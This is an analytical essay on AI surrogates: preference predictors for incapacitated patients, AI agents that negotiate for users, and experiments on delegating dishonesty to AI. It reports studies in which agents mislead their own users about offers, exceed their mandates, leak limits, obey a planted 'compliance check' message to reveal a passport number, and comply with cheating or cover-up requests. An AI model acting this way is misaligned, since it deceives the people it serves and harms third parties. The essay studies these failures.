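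In the scenarios with enough information for a comparison, the rule was right in 78.5% of cases and the surrogates in 78.4%. The surrogates' accuracy was higher than their overall average of 68%, probably because many of the harder scenarios were left out. They may have matched the rule by recognising some patients with unusual wishes while misjudging some with common ones, so the tie doesn't show that they knew nothing about individuals.

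In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a fuller version, the Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would survey many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and the treatment they would want in various situations. A statistical model would then compare an incapacitated patient with the respondents and estimate a probability, for instance a 90% chance that someone like Ruth would refuse resuscitation in her condition.

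In *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024) proposed fine-tuning a language model on the patient's own emails, social media posts and medical records. If possible, they would add her answers to questions about treatment, or her choices in games that make her trade one value against another. Relatives could supply missing information after she lost capacity. Engineers could give medical material more influence by training the model on it more times than on, say, her shopping history.

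Besides a treatment choice, this personalised predictor would estimate how strongly Ruth held the preference, how certain she was of it, and how she would want others to decide, including how much she would want her family involved. Earp and colleagues call the result a "digital psychological twin" and give the example of a 26-year-old woman in a persistent vegetative state, whose husband and parents disagree about what she would have wanted. Most women like her might refuse tube feeding, but her own writing might show that she would accept it.

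### What the tests have measured

Nobody had built and formally tested such a twin by April 2026, when the same team answered its critics. The nearest thing is a predictor built from survey data. In *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction*, Starke, Schopp and colleagues (2025) used the answers of 1,811 Swiss participants in a long-running European survey of older people to train three models to predict whether someone would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used demographic facts, another used information that hospitals usually have on record, and the third used richer information about personal preferences. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, averaged over five rounds in which the model predicted the answers of people left out of its training.

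All three models did better than the participants' own partners. This is more informative than comparing 70.6% with the older 68%, because the models and the partners were predicting the same people's answers to the same question. But the comparison used only one question, and if about 70% of the participants wanted resuscitation, a model could score 70% by predicting that everybody did.

Language models have reached similar scores on a different task. In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues created 50 artificial patients from the answers of real people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with 70.5% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers varied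 the number of examples, accuracy rose from 53% with five to 64% with ten, and more examples added little after that. In their follow-up, *Can AI Learn Patient Preferences?*, they start from the worry that such results may come from patients wanting much the same things, which left it unclear whether a model could identify the patients who differ.

The highest score comes from the smallest test, *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (Sim, Quek and colleagues, 2025). Fifteen people in workshops trained a program to speak for them in planning their future care, and they agreed with it 86.7% of the time. That is too few people to establish a general rate, and people who have just trained a program may be more willing than usual to accept its answers.

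In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) hope for about 85% accuracy, "much better than most human surrogates", because Park and colleagues reported that figure for an early version of their simulations. But the 85% was normalised against how consistent people's own answers were. The model's raw match rate was a little under 70%, so the simulations are no evidence that a model would predict correctly for 85% of patients. The raw rate isn't directly comparable with the surrogates' 68%, because many survey questions offer more than two answers.

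### When the relative and the model disagree

Say that Ruth's son thinks she would want her doctors to restart her heart, and a model predicts that she would refuse. Relatives are right 68% of the time, and the model is right 75% of the time. We might conclude that there is a 75% chance that Ruth would refuse. But the model's 75% is an average over all patients, including the many cases in which the relative agrees with it. If the two make their mistakes independently, they will both be right about 0.75 × 0.68, or 51%, of patients. A hundred patients would divide like this:

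| | Relative right | Relative wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Model right** | 51 | 24 |
| **Model wrong** | 17 | 8 |

The two disagree about 41 patients, and the model is right about 24 of them (59%). When they agree, they are right about 51 of 59 patients (86%).

Their mistakes may not be independent, because both could get the same unusual wishes wrong. The model would still be right more often than the relatives when the two disagree. It is right about seven more patients in every hundred, and that lead can only come from the disagreements. If they disagree about a fraction *D* of all patients, the model is right in ½ + 0.035/*D* of the disagreements. *D* can't be more than 0.57, the sum of their two error rates, so the model is right in at least 56% of them. A hospital that knew only the two accuracy figures would therefore satisfy more patients by following the model.

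However, the table could look the same even if the model used no information about Ruth. Suppose that 75 of the hundred patients would refuse resuscitation, and the model predicts refusal for everybody. Its prediction is correct for 75 of them. If relatives are right about 68% of the patients who would refuse and 68% of those who wouldn't, every number in the table stays the same.

In that case, her son is the only source of information about Ruth in particular. His answer raises the chance that she would want resuscitation from 25% to about 41%. The chance would rise above 50% if he had better evidence than most relatives and people with such evidence were right more than 75% of the time. For example, Ruth might have visited a friend in hospital last month and told her son afterwards that she would want the doctors to try everything. A vague memory that they once discussed the subject wouldn't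 be enough, since such talks seem to help so little.

The model and the relatives also make mistakes about different patients. In this example, relatives misjudge about a third of the patients who would refuse and a third of those who would accept. The model misjudges every patient who would accept and none who would refuse. If members of a religious community nearly always want a treatment that most people decline, the model would be wrong about nearly all of them, even though it is more accurate than relatives overall.

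It can be right to act on the less probable answer. If the doctors let Ruth die when she would have wanted to live, nobody can undo the mistake, but if they resuscitate her when she would not have wanted it, they can usually withdraw treatment later. The odds are 24 to 17 against her wanting resuscitation, so anyone who thinks the first mistake is more than about 1.4 times as bad as the second should side with her son.

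### Other people's preferences as evidence

The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin compares the population-based predictor to a problem in law. A bus injures a pedestrian at night, and the only evidence about whose bus it was is that one company runs 80% of the buses in town. The company is probably responsible, but many people think a court shouldn't make it pay damages on that evidence alone. Lawyers call such evidence "naked" statistics. Sharadin argues that a prediction from Ruth's age and religion is the same sort of evidence, so anyone who objects to it in court should also worry about it in hospital. Another philosopher, Stephen John, argues that decisions for a patient should rest on the reasons and evidence she would have considered herself. Ruth might consider how her mother died, but she is unlikely to refuse treatment because most women her age do.

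One reply to John is that the statistic can help the doctors guess what Ruth would have decided even if it wouldn't have persuaded her. The court can dismiss the claim if the evidence is too weak, but Ruth's doctors have to decide whether to try to restart her heart, however weak their evidence is. If she has no relatives and left no instructions, statistics about similar people may be the best evidence they can get.

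Earp and colleagues add that we don't ask human surrogates to understand the patient's reasons. If Ruth once told her son that she would refuse resuscitation, he can report her wish correctly without knowing her reasons, and nobody would accuse him of disrespecting her. They warn against holding a machine to a higher standard.

This defence works better for a personalised predictor than for a population-based one. The son's report depends on Ruth's preference, since he would have reported the opposite if she had told him the opposite. Her age and religion would have produced the same prediction whatever she had said. A model trained on her own words could also depend on her preference, provided that different words would have led it to a different prediction.

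Training on someone's words doesn't guarantee this. The model may instead express the views most common in its original training, in her style. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026), a pilot study of models for clinical use, found that the models had different default leanings and shifted only partly when patients stated their values. Peng and colleagues' digital twins also gained very little accuracy from a person's earlier answers. A fair test of a personalised predictor would therefore compare it with the same model without the personal data, especially for patients whose wishes are unusual.

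Earp and colleagues suggest that a predictor could also give reasons. For example, it could cite an email in which the patient, distressed by a friend's father's stroke, wrote that she would never want to live like that. The family could check that the email exists and decide how much it matters. They couldn't tell whether the email had influenced the prediction, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had nothing to do with its answer, but a real email is useful evidence either way.

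### The person she was and the person she is

People often misjudge what they will want once they are ill. Many healthy people who say they would rather die than live with a serious disability come to value their lives after becoming disabled. Torke, Alexander and Lantos (2008), in *Substituted Judgment*, argue that the evidence undermines the moral basis of substituted judgment. *Patient preference predictors revisited* criticizes predictors for leaving out time, setting and relationships, using intensive care after severe brain injury as its case.

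Earp and colleagues reply that a predictor could include what Ruth wrote in the last few weeks before her stroke, while an advance directive may be many years old. That helps if she had changed her mind by then, but nothing she wrote before the stroke can show how she would feel after six months in a wheelchair. Evidence about other people might be more useful for that. If researchers asked people about their wishes before and after such a stroke, they could see which kinds of people change their minds.

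Whether a patient's earlier wishes should bind her at all is a separate question. The philosopher Ronald Dworkin discussed Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed remarkably happy. Suppose that years earlier she had signed an instruction to refuse treatment for any other life-threatening illness. Dworkin thought her doctors should obey it, because it expressed her view of how her whole life should go. The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser replied that they owe more to the woman in front of them, who enjoys her days and no longer has the concerns that led her to sign. In Parfit's terms, the psychological connections between the earlier and later Margo may be quite weak.

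A more accurate predictor wouldn't resolve this dispute, and might obscure it. A model trained on everything Margo wrote before her illness would predict what she wanted then, with almost no input from her as she is now. Earp and colleagues accept that a patient's current attitudes deserve attention, both as clues to what she used to want and in their own right. Ruth's case is easier in this respect because, while she is in a coma, she has no current wishes that could conflict with her earlier ones.

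### Wanting one's family to decide

Ruth might also care who decides. She may want her son to decide even if he gets it wrong, because she trusts him or wants him to feel that he did what he could for her. Replacing him with a model would then go against her wishes, even if the model predicted her treatment choice perfectly.

Earp and colleagues cite research in which only 21.8% of patients continued to put family involvement first after learning that relatives often don't know what patients want. That is some reason not to assume that everyone wants their family to decide, though more than one patient in five still put family involvement first. Others want to spare their families the burden of deciding. The philosopher Jakob Mainz points out that people can also object to how somebody works out their preferences. Ruth might not mind a model using her answers to a medical questionnaire but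 hate the idea of it searching her old messages.

Earp and colleagues respond by making the predictor voluntary and letting people choose which data it may use. If Ruth left no instructions, they suggest that the predictor might also infer whether she would want it used, and with which data. That prediction could guide her son, but permission to use the predictor would have to come from him or from the law.

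They would therefore leave the decision with the family and treat the prediction as further evidence. The bioethicist Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby and her colleagues doubt that this would work in practice, because families in distress might find it hard to resist a direct, numerical answer. A relative who disagreed might also feel obliged to prove the model wrong. Earp and colleagues point out that relatives already have to give reasons when they disagree with doctors, and that a conflicting prediction could lead a son to notice that he is protecting himself from grief. Both effects are plausible, and only trials with real families could show which is more common.

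### The choice she would make or the one she would endorse

Suppose Ruth needs medicine through a drip but has always been so afraid of needles that she would have refused it. If substituted judgement means choosing what she would have chosen, her son should refuse it for her. Schwan, a critic of Earp and colleagues, asked whether a predictor should aim for the choice the patient would have made or the one that best fits the patient's values. Earp and colleagues favour the second, because they don't want a predictor to reproduce refusals that come from irrational fear, weakness of will or a passing mood.

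This seems right in the needle case, but the tests so far have not measured reflective preferences. Researchers scored the predictors against what people said or chose when asked, so a model that predicted Ruth's refusal would be marked correct. To test for reflective preferences, researchers could give healthy volunteers the facts and time to discuss them with a doctor, and score the model against the answers they then give.

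It is harder to decide which motives to discount. A fear of needles and a religious objection to blood transfusions can both lead someone to refuse a treatment that would save her life. A doctor who doesn't share the religion may see both as irrational, though the patient would call the first a weakness and the second part of who she is. The further a prediction departs from what she would say, the more it depends on someone else's theory about her, as with Pitkin's trustee. So the predicted choice should be the default, and anyone who overrides it should need evidence that the patient herself disowned the motive behind it. It would be enough if Ruth had once told her son, "If I ever need a drip, don't let me talk you out of it."

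A competent patient can settle much of this in advance. Some commentators have proposed using a personalised predictor to draft an advance directive, which she would then correct and approve. Once approved, the draft would be her own instruction rather than a guess about her wishes. Directives are far from a complete solution. The American study that I.M. Matters describes found that most people who had one received the care they had specified, but Earp and colleagues cite a later review that found no evidence that planning ahead makes this more likely. Still, correcting a draft would take less effort than filling in a blank form. Ruth, for example, could cross out drips if the draft listed them among the treatments she would refuse.

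## Software that bargains for its user

Someone who sends a program to bargain for her can usually say what she wants, unlike a patient in a coma. Suppose Ruth is selling her bicycle through an agent program. She would accept as little as $100, and the buyer would pay up to $160. If she dealt with the buyer herself, she would settle at $120, because haggling embarrasses her and she gives in at the first long silence. Her agent refuses every offer until the buyer reaches $150, then accepts.

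Economists call the lowest price a seller would accept her *reservation price*, and anything she gets above it her *surplus*. At $120, Ruth's surplus would have been $20, and the buyer would have paid $40 less than his maximum. At $150, her surplus is $50, and he pays $10 less than his maximum. A perfect duplicate of Ruth would also have given in at $120, so the agent earned her $30 more by bargaining differently than she would have.

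Now suppose haggling doesn't embarrass Ruth at all. The buyer is a student who lives downstairs, and Ruth would give up $40 to finish the sale in five minutes and stay on good terms with him. A quick, friendly sale at $120 is then worth as much to her as a drawn-out one at $160. If the agent bargains for three days and gets $150, it raises the price by $30 but leaves her $10 worse off. Holding out for the extra $30 benefits her only if a quick, friendly sale is worth less than that to her, which can't be judged from the price alone.

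Ruth's past sales don't show her reason either. She settles at $120 whether she acts from embarrassment or neighbourliness, so a program trained on her records would predict $120 in both cases. Copying her would serve her if her motive was neighbourliness, but cost her $30 if it was embarrassment. The two motives differ in whether she would defend the habit, as a patient might defend a religious objection to treatment but not a fear of needles.

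### One bicycle at two prices

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a real market of this kind, which the company ran among 69 of its employees in December 2025. Claude, the company's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The researchers turned the answers into instructions for the agents and gave each employee $100 to spend. The agents then advertised, haggled and closed deals without consulting anyone, and the employees met afterwards to hand over the goods. The agents made 186 deals worth just over $4,000.

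The researchers ran the market four times in parallel, though only one run counted. In two runs every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most advanced model. In the other two, each employee had an even chance of getting the smaller Haiku 4.5 instead. Opus sold one employee's broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold it to the same buyer for $38. Across all four runs, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku for the same item when selling and paid $2.45 less when buying, in a market where the median price was $12. The bicycle's owner had given one interview for all four runs, so the owner's wishes and character did not cause the $27 difference.

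Employees with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. On a seven-point scale with 4 as perfectly fair, employees rated deals by Opus at 4.05 and deals by Haiku at 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred what they got with Opus and 11 what they got with Haiku, a split that could easily be chance. Anthropic worries that people with worse agents may lose money without realising it. That could well happen, and the ratings fit it, but they also fit the possibility that some of these employees cared more about clearing out a cupboard than about three dollars, and so lost little that mattered to them.

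The employees' instructions about how to bargain made less difference than which model bargained for them. One employee wanted his coworkers to think of him as "nice and not a haggler", while another told his agent to negotiate hard and start low. Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on whether things sold, or on prices once the researchers allowed for aggressive sellers' higher asking prices. The agents could follow instructions about manner, and one haggled throughout as a cowboy down on his luck because its user had asked it to. Whether the agent succeeded for the man who wanted to seem nice depends on what his coworkers thought of him, which sale prices don't measure.

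Another agent bought its user a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The choice matched his taste almost perfectly, but the agent had no information about what he owned, and he didn't need a second snowboard.

For *Project Swap* (2026), a follow-up by Anthropic, employees in six offices each brought a book to give away, chatted with Claude for about five minutes about what they liked to read, and sent an agent to trade for a book they would enjoy. The employees also ranked ten books, and their agents' rankings of the same books agreed with theirs on 61% of pairs, where guessing would give 50%. Anthropic concluded that the market fell short mainly because the agents knew too little about the people they represented, not because they traded badly.

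### What gets through the instructions

Agents that run on the same model can get different deals depending on who instructs them. In *Agentic Interactions*, Imas, Lee and Misra (2026) had people write their own instructions for buying and selling agents, then compared the results with negotiations between people in the same setting. The agents' results varied at least as much as the people's. When the researchers matched agents with different opponents, the results depended on who had written the instructions. The writers' gender and personality helped predict how well their agents did, even though the agents had no information about either.

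Differences between people remain when they delegate bargaining to agents, but that doesn't mean the agents bargain like their users. Some patterns were the reverse of those in negotiations between people, which couldn't happen if each agent reproduced its user's behaviour. Imas, Lee and Misra also found that people differ in what they call "machine fluency", the ability to instruct an agent to pursue what they want. A shy seller who writes clear instructions might therefore do better through an agent than a confident seller who writes vague ones, even though the confident seller would do better in person.

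Anthropic acknowledges that its own result is somewhat in tension with this, but the two may be compatible. Claude interviewed everyone in Anthropic's trial, which could have evened out differences in how well people explain themselves. The researchers also tested how aggressive the instructions were, not how clear they were. With only 69 participants, the trial could also have missed a modest effect.

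### Advice, coaching or handing it over

Ruth could keep some control by letting the agent advise her while she talks to the buyer. In *Choose Your Agent*, Zhu, Thain and colleagues (2026) compared three ways of dividing the work. They put 243 people into groups of three to trade coloured chips. Each colour was worth a different amount to each player, so a swap such as seven red chips for three green ones could leave both sides better off. Players knew only their own values. They took turns to propose a trade, which the other two could accept or decline. Each player's score was the value they had gained after nine turns.

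Everyone played three games, with a different kind of help in each. The Advisor suggested a move, which the player could change. The Coach commented on a move the player had drafted. The Delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it. All three used the same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, and players could choose to play any turn without help. The researchers measured a group's surplus as a percentage of the most it could have gained. Groups without AI had reached 53.7% in an earlier experiment.

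| Kind of help | Change in group surplus, in percentage points | Value created per trade when AI helped with the proposal | Value created per trade when the player proposed alone | Share who would choose it for another game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advisor | +0.6 | 3.20 | 2.68 | 44% |
| Coach | +2.6 | 2.90 | 2.75 | 15% |
| Delegate | +8.4 | 3.29 | 3.11 | 19% |

The remaining 21% wanted no help. Users gained the most with the Delegate, and the Advisor was the most popular, but the evidence for the Delegate's gain is weak. Taken alone, a gain that large would arise by chance about 3% of the time. After the researchers corrected for having made three comparisons, that rose to 10%, which is too high to be statistically significant, although they call the gain significant in their summary. The groups without AI also came from a separate experiment and might have differed in other ways.

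Zhu and colleagues blame a "human filter", meaning that people who receive a good suggestion change or ignore it and go back to cautious trades that feel fair, such as one chip for one chip. The Delegate avoids this by making the move itself. The trades only partly support this explanation. Players completed 158 trades that began with the AI's help in Advisor games and 160 in Delegate games, and the Advisor trades were nearly as valuable. The larger difference was in the trades that players proposed alone, worth 3.11 in Delegate games and 2.68 in Advisor games. Zhu and colleagues think the Delegate's proposals improved everyone's offers. That is possible, but players chose when to use the AI, so the experiment can't separate its influence from the kinds of turn on which they used it. The model also took more than ten seconds of each sixty-second turn, which left people with an Advisor or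 Coach less time to think.

Software can also split things evenly when another division would be better. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026) had pairs of language models divide resources between their own projects, without representing any people. Each model could find the best joint plan when it worked alone with all the information. When the projects conflicted most, pairs found that plan in only about a third of rounds, partly because they accepted equal shares or kept to an early proposal.

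Players weren't necessarily mistaken to prefer the Advisor. One who chose it wrote, "I also like that I still have full control." The instructions hadn't mentioned that the model traded better than most people, so players didn't knowingly give up gains for control, but some might have been willing to. The game's scoring gives every chip a fixed value and no value to a fair swap or a sense of control. That is reasonable for an experiment about chips. But if the neighbourly Ruth changed her Advisor's $150 to $120, her filtering of its advice would produce the result she wanted.

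### Limits, permission and secrets

An agent can exceed its permission or give away a secret and still get a good price. In *Faithful Delegates?*, Liu (2026) tests for this with SovereignNegotiation-Bench, a set of 1,764 simulated negotiations over matters such as refunds, medical bills, deposits and second-hand sales. The agent's mandate sets two thresholds. The agent may accept any offer above the higher one without asking, must ask its principal before accepting an offer between the two, and must never accept an offer below the lower one.

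For the bicycle, Ruth might set the thresholds at $130 and $100. If the buyer offers $115, her agent has to check with her. In 30% of the benchmark's situations, the principal raises the lower limit at the third turn. Ruth might discover that similar bicycles are selling for more and raise her lower limit to $120. If her agent asked her about $115 before the change and accepts it afterwards, it is following an outdated mandate. After such a change, 13% of the agreements that models reached met only the old limit.

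The agent must also keep certain facts private and get approval before it shares some documents. To measure how much a leak hurts the principal, Liu scripted the other side to offer exactly the principal's lower limit, and refuse to move, if the agent reveals it. A simple rule-following program that did not reveal the limit averaged a surplus of 0.70, on a scale where 0 is the principal's limit and 1 is the best deal a faithful agent could get. When Liu added one sentence disclosing the limit, the surplus fell to zero.

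Liu counts a negotiation as a "faithful success" if the agent breaks no limit, skips no required approval, leaks no secret, and either reaches an agreement within the mandate or, where none is possible, ends without one. The 17 models tested achieved this between 6% and 75% of the time, compared with 92% for the rule-following program, which Liu had written with some inside knowledge of how the scenarios worked. Of the models' agreements, 48% involved at least one breach. In 29% of the agreements with a breach, the principal still got more than her limit, so the agent would have looked successful on price alone.

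Agents failed much more often by revealing their user's limit than by breaking it. In one example, an internet provider offered a customer a $140 credit. Her agent asked for $165 but added that she would complain to the regulator unless she got at least $145, and the provider gave her $145. Another agent sent the other side its user's home address and passport number because a message claimed that an automated compliance check required them. Depending on the model, agents obeyed planted instructions like this in 5% to 57% of the negotiations that contained them.

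Unauthorised agreements were easier to prevent than leaks. With one model, Liu added ordinary code that blocked binding steps the principal hadn't authorised. This removed nearly all the unauthorised agreements but none of the leaks, because the code didn't check the agent's messages.

A faithful copy of Ruth could do badly on this benchmark. If she tends to tell pleasant buyers, "I only want a hundred for it," the copy would too. The secret is Ruth's to give away, and her agent may not reveal it merely because she probably would have, since she hasn't released the agent from keeping it.

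The scores probably understate what the best current agents can do. Liu tested only models that anyone can download, none larger than 120 billion parameters, and switched off or reduced their step-by-step reasoning. The scripted opponent is also harsher than today's models, which often fail to exploit an opponent's limit even when they have learned it. A better score wouldn't help the neighbourly Ruth, because the benchmark's principals have limits and secrets but none wants to stay on good terms with the buyer.

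### When the user takes part

An agent that has to ask Ruth about $115 must also describe the offer to her accurately. Pan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent Acts Differently When You're Around*, studied what happens when a user takes part in the negotiation. They ran 11,200 negotiations with eight models and seven games, one of them a bicycle sale. In half of the runs, the agent received a written description of its user's preferences and bargained alone. In the other half, it had to learn those preferences by asking the user, who was played by another language model. The user could answer questions during the negotiation and had to approve the final deal, but couldn't see the messages between the two agents.

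Agents with a user got payouts 13.7% higher on average, and 12.4% higher in the bicycle sale. The gain disappeared when the user answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you", and about half of it remained when she gave real answers only at the start.

The agents also became less accurate about what their users wanted. They presented a flexible preference as a fixed demand in 17.4% of negotiations when they had a user, compared with 2.9% when they did not. One user described a figure as a strong target but not a hard minimum, and told the agent not to invent a stricter limit. The agent then told the other side that the figure was "non-negotiable". Such bluffs had almost no relation to the user's payout.

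Agents also misled their own users in 14.3% of negotiations, mostly by misreporting the state of the bargaining. One urged its user to accept a deal, claiming the seller wouldn't lower the price, though the seller had never said so. Another, whose user had left everything to it, said it would make a counteroffer but accepted the other side's proposal, then blamed "the system".

The 14.3% doesn't show that having a user present makes agents behave worse, because an agent without a user has nobody to misreport to. Conduct towards the other side is a fairer comparison. Agents made false or unsupported statements, or offers outside the agreed scope, in 5.5% of negotiations with a user present, compared with 2.6% without one. Longer conversations accounted for only about a third of the increase. But the two conditions also differed in how the agent learned the preferences, and real people may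 affect agents differently from simulated ones.

Claude Haiku 4.5 misled its user in half of its negotiations, but GPT-5.6 Terra did so in only 1.6%, so delegating a negotiation doesn't inevitably mean being misled. Pan and colleagues used another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, to identify the bad behaviour, and the two OpenAI models they tested had the lowest rates of misleading users. Using a judge model from another company would help check that ranking.

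Misreporting undermines the approval that is supposed to keep the principal in charge. Suppose the buyer has offered $135 and the agent tells Ruth that he won't go above $115. If she agrees to $115, the agent has asked for permission as the mandate requires, but she has approved the deal without knowing about the higher offer.

### Loyalty and imitation

A loyal agent should hold out for more if Ruth would take $120 out of embarrassment, and settle early if she would take it to be neighbourly. The agent needs to know which of her habits she would want it to have, and it can't learn that by predicting more accurately that she would take $120. She can often tell it in a sentence, such as "Get what you can, but be nice, because he lives downstairs."

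The old dispute over whether a representative should follow orders or use his own judgement is easier to settle when software bargains for someone. A member of parliament can't consult thousands of voters about every amendment, and a doctor can't consult a patient in a coma, but an agent selling Ruth's bicycle can send her a message. Her past behaviour can still help it decide what to ask. If she has given three lamps to people in her building, the agent has good reason to ask whether she wants to bargain with a neighbour at all. If it can't reach her, it should hold out for a higher price more readily with a stranger than with a neighbour, since a few lost dollars matter less than a lasting quarrel with someone in her building.

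The agent should keep to Ruth's limits even when it has good reason to think that crossing them would please her. A buyer might offer $95 and promise to collect the bicycle within the hour. Ruth might be delighted, but she set a minimum of $100, and the agent can check with her in one message. If agents could cross a limit whenever they predicted that their users wouldn't mind, the limit wouldn't protect Ruth from agents that predicted wrongly, which are the ones she most needs protection from.

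Ruth's interest in a high price doesn't justify every way of getting one. Suppose the agent invents a rival buyer and gets $155. Ruth makes $5 more than she would have through honest bargaining, but the agent has lied to her neighbour in her name. If she would never tell such a lie, resemblance matters again, as a limit on the agent's methods. Even if she would, the agent still shouldn't lie, because the student has a claim to honest dealing that doesn't depend on Ruth's character. Some people may also find it easier to cheat through a machine than in person, which is another reason not to let the principal's own standards decide what the agent may do.

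When an agent chooses a price and a manner, this kind of loyalty is roughly fidelity to Ruth's reflective preference rather than to her likely behaviour. But an agent could match that preference perfectly and still treat her badly. It might get exactly the $120 that the neighbourly Ruth would endorse, and tell her that the student had refused to pay more when he had offered $140. She would be content with the sale, but she would have lost the chance to decide for herself whether to give him the $20.

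## The die-roll experiments: what people let a machine do for them

Suppose Ruth would never invent a rival buyer to get a better price for her bicycle. She might still tell her agent to get as much as it can, and then not ask how it did. In *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025) tested whether people cheat more when a machine does it for them, and whether the way they instruct the machine matters. They ran 13 experiments, grouped into four main studies, with more than 8,000 participants.

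The first two studies used a standard test of honesty. Each participant saw ten rolls of a die on a screen and reported the numbers, earning one cent for each point reported. Everyone saw the same rolls: 6, 6, 3, 1, 4, 5, 3, 3, 1 and 3. An honest participant earned 35 cents, and one who reported ten sixes earned 60. The sums are tiny, but *Corrupted by Algorithms?* (2023), which used a similar task, notes that people who lie in that task are also more likely to travel without a ticket and miss work without a reason.

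In the first study, Köbis and colleagues randomly divided 597 Americans into four groups. One group reported the rolls themselves, and the other three had a simple program do it for them.

| Who reported the rolls | What the participant did | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Entered each number | 95% |
| A program that followed rules | Chose which number to report for each face of the die | About 75% |
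| A program that learned from examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports: accurate, sometimes inflated, or all sixes | About 50% |
| A program with a goal | Set a seven-step dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

The researchers had not expected honesty to drop from 95% to 75%. People in the rules group had to spell out every false number, so vague instructions can't explain why more of them cheated. Delegating the task seems to have made some difference in itself.

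Random choices could explain why only 15% of people counted as honest with the dial, but not why so many chose the profit end. Only the setting at the accurate end counted as honest, so choosing at random among the seven settings would have put about 14% of people there and 14% at the profit end. According to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of those who cheated chose the profit end, which is at least 28% of the group. Some participants may also have assumed that researchers who offered a setting called "maximize profit" didn't mind if they used it. New labels for the two ends, "not prioritize profit at all" and "fully prioritize profit", gave similar results, but they still presented profit as an acceptable goal.

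The second study, with 801 people, let participants in the three program groups choose whether to delegate. About half did, and they were about as honest as the corresponding groups in the first study. No independent team seems to have repeated the experiments yet. Deer, Krishna and Zhang (2025), in *Replication Report*, reproduced the main results of *Corrupted by Algorithms?* from its data, but participants in that study received advice and then reported for themselves. Advice to be dishonest made them about 15% more dishonest, whether or not they knew it came from an AI.

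### A lie that nobody spelled out

Suppose Ruth is in the dial group and chooses a middle setting. The program turns each setting into a target for the total, between the true 35 and the maximum of 60. If her target is 45, the program changes randomly chosen rolls, one at a time, until the ten numbers add up to 45. It might report 6, 6, 4, 3, 5, 5, 5, 4, 3 and 4. Seven of the ten reports would be false, and Ruth would earn an extra ten cents.

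Ruth could have earned the same amount in the rules group by telling the program to report a 4 whenever the die showed a 1 or a 3, but she would have had to look at a 1 on the screen and enter a 4 beside it. With the dial, she got a lie told without having to spell it out, because she only expressed a view about how much profit matters. The program had no intent to deceive anyone either, since it only adjusted a list of numbers to reach a total.

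People can be just as vague in ordinary language. In the third study, 390 participants wrote instructions for both a human delegate and a language model. Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* quotes one who told the AI to do what it thought was right, but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". Based on the die-roll reports participants said they had wanted, 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating. That is close to the figure for rules and far below the 85% who cheated with the dial, so the dial result is a poor guide to what people will ask of a chatbot.

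Independent raters thought that 40% of the same instructions asked for cheating. Most of the difference came from instructions that the raters read as requests to cheat a little. The raters may have been too suspicious, but someone who hints at cheating can also deny afterwards that they intended it.

### Delegates who refused

Köbis and colleagues then gave the written instructions to 975 people and to GPT-4, which was already old when the results appeared. The human delegates could earn a bonus for reporting what the writer had wanted. Both kinds of delegate followed honest instructions more than 96% of the time. When the writer wanted the maximum regardless of the rolls, GPT-4 complied in 93% of cases and people in 42%. The pattern stayed the same when the researchers gave each kind of delegate the instructions meant for the other, so it didn't arise just because the writers were blunter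 with the machine.

The fourth study replaced the die with a tax return. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and then declared their income, 35% of which went to the Red Cross. GPT-4 carried out 61% of the requests to declare nothing, and people carried out 26%. Participants also wanted slightly more cheating from machines than from people. On average, they meant a machine to declare 82.9% of their income and a person to declare 85.0%. The die-roll task had shown no clear difference in the amount of cheating participants wanted from each.

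Three other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, also carried out most of the requests to cheat. A general reminder that dishonesty is wrong had little effect on them. A flat ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's message, worked best. As the researchers admit, such a ban would be hard to write for every task, and someone who wants to cheat is unlikely to add one.

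Newer models may refuse more often, though the evidence is mixed. For *I must delete the evidence* (2026), researchers told 16 models to protect a company's profits in a scenario that involved fraud and violence. Twelve helped cover up the crimes in at least half of the tests. The four that resisted included GPT-5.2 and the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which had readily misreported dice. A model's refusal to hide a violent crime is therefore weak evidence that it would refuse to misreport a die roll to add ten cents to somebody's earnings.

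An agent can also break rules when its user has asked for nothing improper. *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?* (2026) found that purchasing agents treated a company's rule about certified suppliers as one more factor to weigh against saving money. They broke the rule openly and gave their reasons. An employee who had asked only for a good price would have learned of the violation if she read the agent's explanation.

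### Which of the two is Ruth?

In the first study, some people used the dial and others reported for themselves, so it doesn't show any individual doing both. But the groups were assigned at random, so they should have been much alike. If 95% of people are honest when reporting for themselves and 85% cheat with the dial, then at least 80% would do both, because 95 + 85 − 100 = 80. A program trained on how Ruth reports her own rolls would probably report honestly for her, while one that followed her dial setting would probably cheat, and either could be said to act like Ruth.

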